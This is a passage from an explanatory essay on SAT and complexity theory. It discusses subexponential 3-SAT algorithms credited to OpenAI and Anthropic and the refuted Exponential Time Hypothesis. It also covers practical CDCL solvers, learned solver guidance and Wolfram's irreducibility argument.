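We now replace y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − t)y + tz, where t is a number we can choose. The total becomes 5 − 2t. At t = 1 the second clause is "z or z", so the formula splits into two independent clauses. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in t, its value at t = 1 and its slope there, −2, are enough to recover the count we wanted, which is the value at t = 0.

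For a large formula, the line becomes a polynomial curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and several of its derivatives at multiple splitting points. The groups stay slightly connected even at those points, so the algorithm limits what each group passes on to a few totals, such as how many of its variables are true. It goes through every combination of these totals and can treat the groups independently for each one.

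The work within the groups, the combinations of totals and the rates of change all take time, and reducing one tends to increase another. OpenAI's proof balances them so that each group is a shrinking fraction of all the variables. The algorithm still tries every assignment within a group and never predicts which ones look promising, so the saving comes from a change of representation, as it did with the dominoes on the cut checkerboard.

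Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a sum over a network of tables and simplifies the network in rounds. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), each extra round squares the number of tables and divides the exponent, relative to brute force, by about √2. Squaring a number doubles its digits, so halving the exponent requires an input size with about four times as many digits. This is why the bound contains √log n.

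### No formula is large enough

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported that the practical consequences were unclear. A calculation published the same day in Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* largely settled them. Using OpenAI's own choice of parameters, Szeider found that the version of the algorithm with the best bound simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula that fits in any computer.

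Beyond that size the algorithm uses a cleverer method, but its guarantee becomes useful only for much larger formulas. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof of the best bound. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, they found that the guaranteed running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

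A smaller constant would not help much. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, the effective branching factor for a million variables would still be about 1.63, no better than the method from 1985. The bound would fall below 1.31ⁿ only at around 10⁷⁹ variables.

Majdoddin did the same for Anthropic's algorithm. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowered the size at which it beats the best older methods from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is still about 2 to the power 8.6 billion. He also proved that, in his simplified cost model, no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so tuning the constants cannot make these algorithms practical.

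Experts' long failure to find a method turned out to be weak evidence that none existed, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But the refutation did not shorten the search on any formula that anyone will ever write down.

### The hardness that survives

P versus NP remains open, because the new running time is still far above any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent, roughly n/√log n, is larger than n^c for any such c once n is large. Most of the old hardness results still hold under the weaker hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

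The new saving also applies to some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network, and Independent Set, which asks for a large set of points with no links between them. The saving doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because writing down a tour of n cities takes about n log n bits. Dividing that by √log n gives an exponent of about n√log n, which is larger than the exponent in the roughly 2ⁿ steps the best older method takes.

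In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) extended the saving to all guess-and-check computations, measured by the number of steps that guessing and checking take. They also point out that no such saving is possible if the check relies on a random function that programs can consult but not look inside. Finding the one accepted input among 2ⁿ is then like opening a combination lock without feedback. This limit does not apply to the new algorithms because they can read the clauses.

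### How practical solvers search

Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), the method most practical SAT solvers use. A CDCL solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. For example, if all but one of the conditions in a clause are false, the last one must be true. The solver continues until it has satisfied every clause or reaches a conflict, where every condition in some clause is false.

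Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or not b or c), (not a or not b or d) and (not c or not d). The solver guesses that a is true, sets twenty unrelated variables, and then guesses that b is true. The first two clauses force c and d to be true, which contradicts the third. A simple backtracking program would change b and continue, but it might hit the same conflict again for each of the roughly one million settings of the unrelated variables. A CDCL solver traces the conflict back to a and b and adds the clause (not a or not b). It then returns to its guess about a, where the new clause forces b to be false.

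This pruning is safe because every learned clause follows from the original formula. The solver also prioritizes variables that appeared in recent conflicts. It therefore learns from failed assignments during the search, without a neural network.

If a formula has a solution, a perfect guide would need at most one guess per variable and would never backtrack. If it has none, the solver has to prove that. CDCL's proofs use resolution, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. For some formulas, every resolution proof is enormous. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are n holes. No guide can make a plain CDCL solver fast on these formulas, although a person can see the answer by counting. A solver that can count or use symmetry avoids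 the problem.

### Learned guidance for solvers

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, an early attempt to learn SAT solving from scratch, in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2019). Its network passes messages between variables and clauses. They trained it on random formulas with up to 40 variables, each labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. For about 70% of the satisfiable test formulas with 40 variables, they could read a correct assignment from the network's internal activity. That was a striking result for learning, but ordinary solvers handle formulas of that size almost instantly.

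Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner then used a similar network to guide an existing solver, MiniSat. The network predicted which variables were likely to matter in a proof that a formula has no solution, and the solver occasionally reset its variable priorities to match. With the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, the modified MiniSat solved 10% more of the problems from the 2018 SAT Competition than the original did. As with Vampire, the network took too much computation to run often.

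In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) ran their network only once per formula, before the search started, to give every variable a priority and a preferred value. They trained the network by rewarding shorter solver running times. The method more than halved the average solving time on some kinds of formula.

Language models can also improve a solver's code, which adds no network calls to the search. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Yu, Liang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave language-model agents whole solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. The agents edited the programs, which run to tens of thousands of lines, and kept changes that passed correctness checks and solved more problems. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems. This is good evidence that models can find better search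 rules than experts had. But a competition score does not measure how running time grows with the size of the formula, so it may still grow exponentially under the new rules.

### Formulas with and without patterns

CDCL solvers often handle formulas from chip verification with hundreds of thousands of variables, which would be infeasible if the effective branching factor were anywhere near 1.31. Real designs consist of modules with few connections between them, and most variables follow from a small number of others. Williams, Gomes and Selman named such a small set a backdoor in 2003. In one planning problem with 6,783 variables, they found a backdoor of 12. Trying every setting of those 12 variables takes at most 4,096 attempts, but there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, so the harder part is finding which ones to set.

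Random formulas offer much less to learn. They are hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable, where they change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A random formula with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that solves far larger industrial ones. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all unsatisfiable random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable have only exponentially long resolution proofs. Even with perfect guidance, a CDCL solver would need an exponentially long search on those formulas.

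In cryptographic formulas, the unknown variables are the bits of a secret key. Designers try to ensure that a key with all but one bit correct produces output that looks as wrong as any other guess. A value function then gets no signal until the search finds the key. Nobody has proved that good ciphers lack a hidden pattern, and a proof that they are secure would also prove that P is not equal to NP. The evidence that they lack one is that many people have searched and failed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes that kind of evidence look somewhat weaker, although ciphers have also survived direct attacks by people with strong incentives to break them.

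### Wolfram's argument

Stephen Wolfram thinks limits like these are normal. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that even processes with simple rules are often computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to their outcome. A neural network does a limited amount of computation, so it cannot skip to the outcome of such a process. On this view, science and AI succeed only in "pockets" of reducibility, where a process happens to have regularities.

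His experiments on proof finding use strings of letters and rules for replacing parts of them. A theorem is a claim that the rules can turn one string into another, and a proof is a path through the tree of possible replacements. He tried using machine learning to judge which branches lead towards the target string. This can help where the tree has some regularity, but he argues that irreducibility prevents it from working in general.

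The argument overlooks that some questions about a process can be answered without running it. For example, starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with x² + x + 1 gives 1, 3, 13, 183, 33,673 and so on. The hundredth number has more than 10²⁹ digits, so nobody can write it down, but its last digit is 3 because a number ending in 3 always leads to another number ending in 3. Finding that digit would need no simulation even if there were no shortcut for the middle digits. OpenAI's algorithm similarly counts solutions without examining every assignment, at least on unimaginably large inputs.

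Emil Post and Andrey Markov proved independently in 1947 that no program can decide, for every set of replacement rules and every pair of strings, whether the rules can turn one string into the other. Wolfram is therefore right that no guide can find every proof within a predictable time. But the theorem covers all possible sets of rules, including ones that can simulate any computer program, and it doesn't show which theorems of interest to mathematicians are hard.

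Irreducibility is also hard to prove for a particular process. Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example, fills in rows of black and white cells, and the colour of each cell depends on three cells in the row above. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether computing the colour of the nth cell in the central column takes at least about n steps. Until someone proves that it does, the irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture.

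### Proven, conjectured and observed limits

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Finding the one input that a black box accepts takes about half of all possible tries on average | Proven |
| Plain CDCL takes exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas | Proven |
| No polynomial-time program plays chess perfectly on boards of every size | Proven |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero | Refuted |
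| 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps | Conjectured |
| 3-SAT cannot be solved in polynomial time | Conjectured |
| Breaking a good cipher takes nearly as long as trying every key | Observed |

The proven limits apply when a program cannot look inside the problem, is restricted to one kind of reasoning, or must handle artificial cases of every size. The conjectures about 3-SAT cover all possible algorithms, and a single new method could refute them. Brunner and colleagues discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace the Satisfiability Hypothesis if it also fails.
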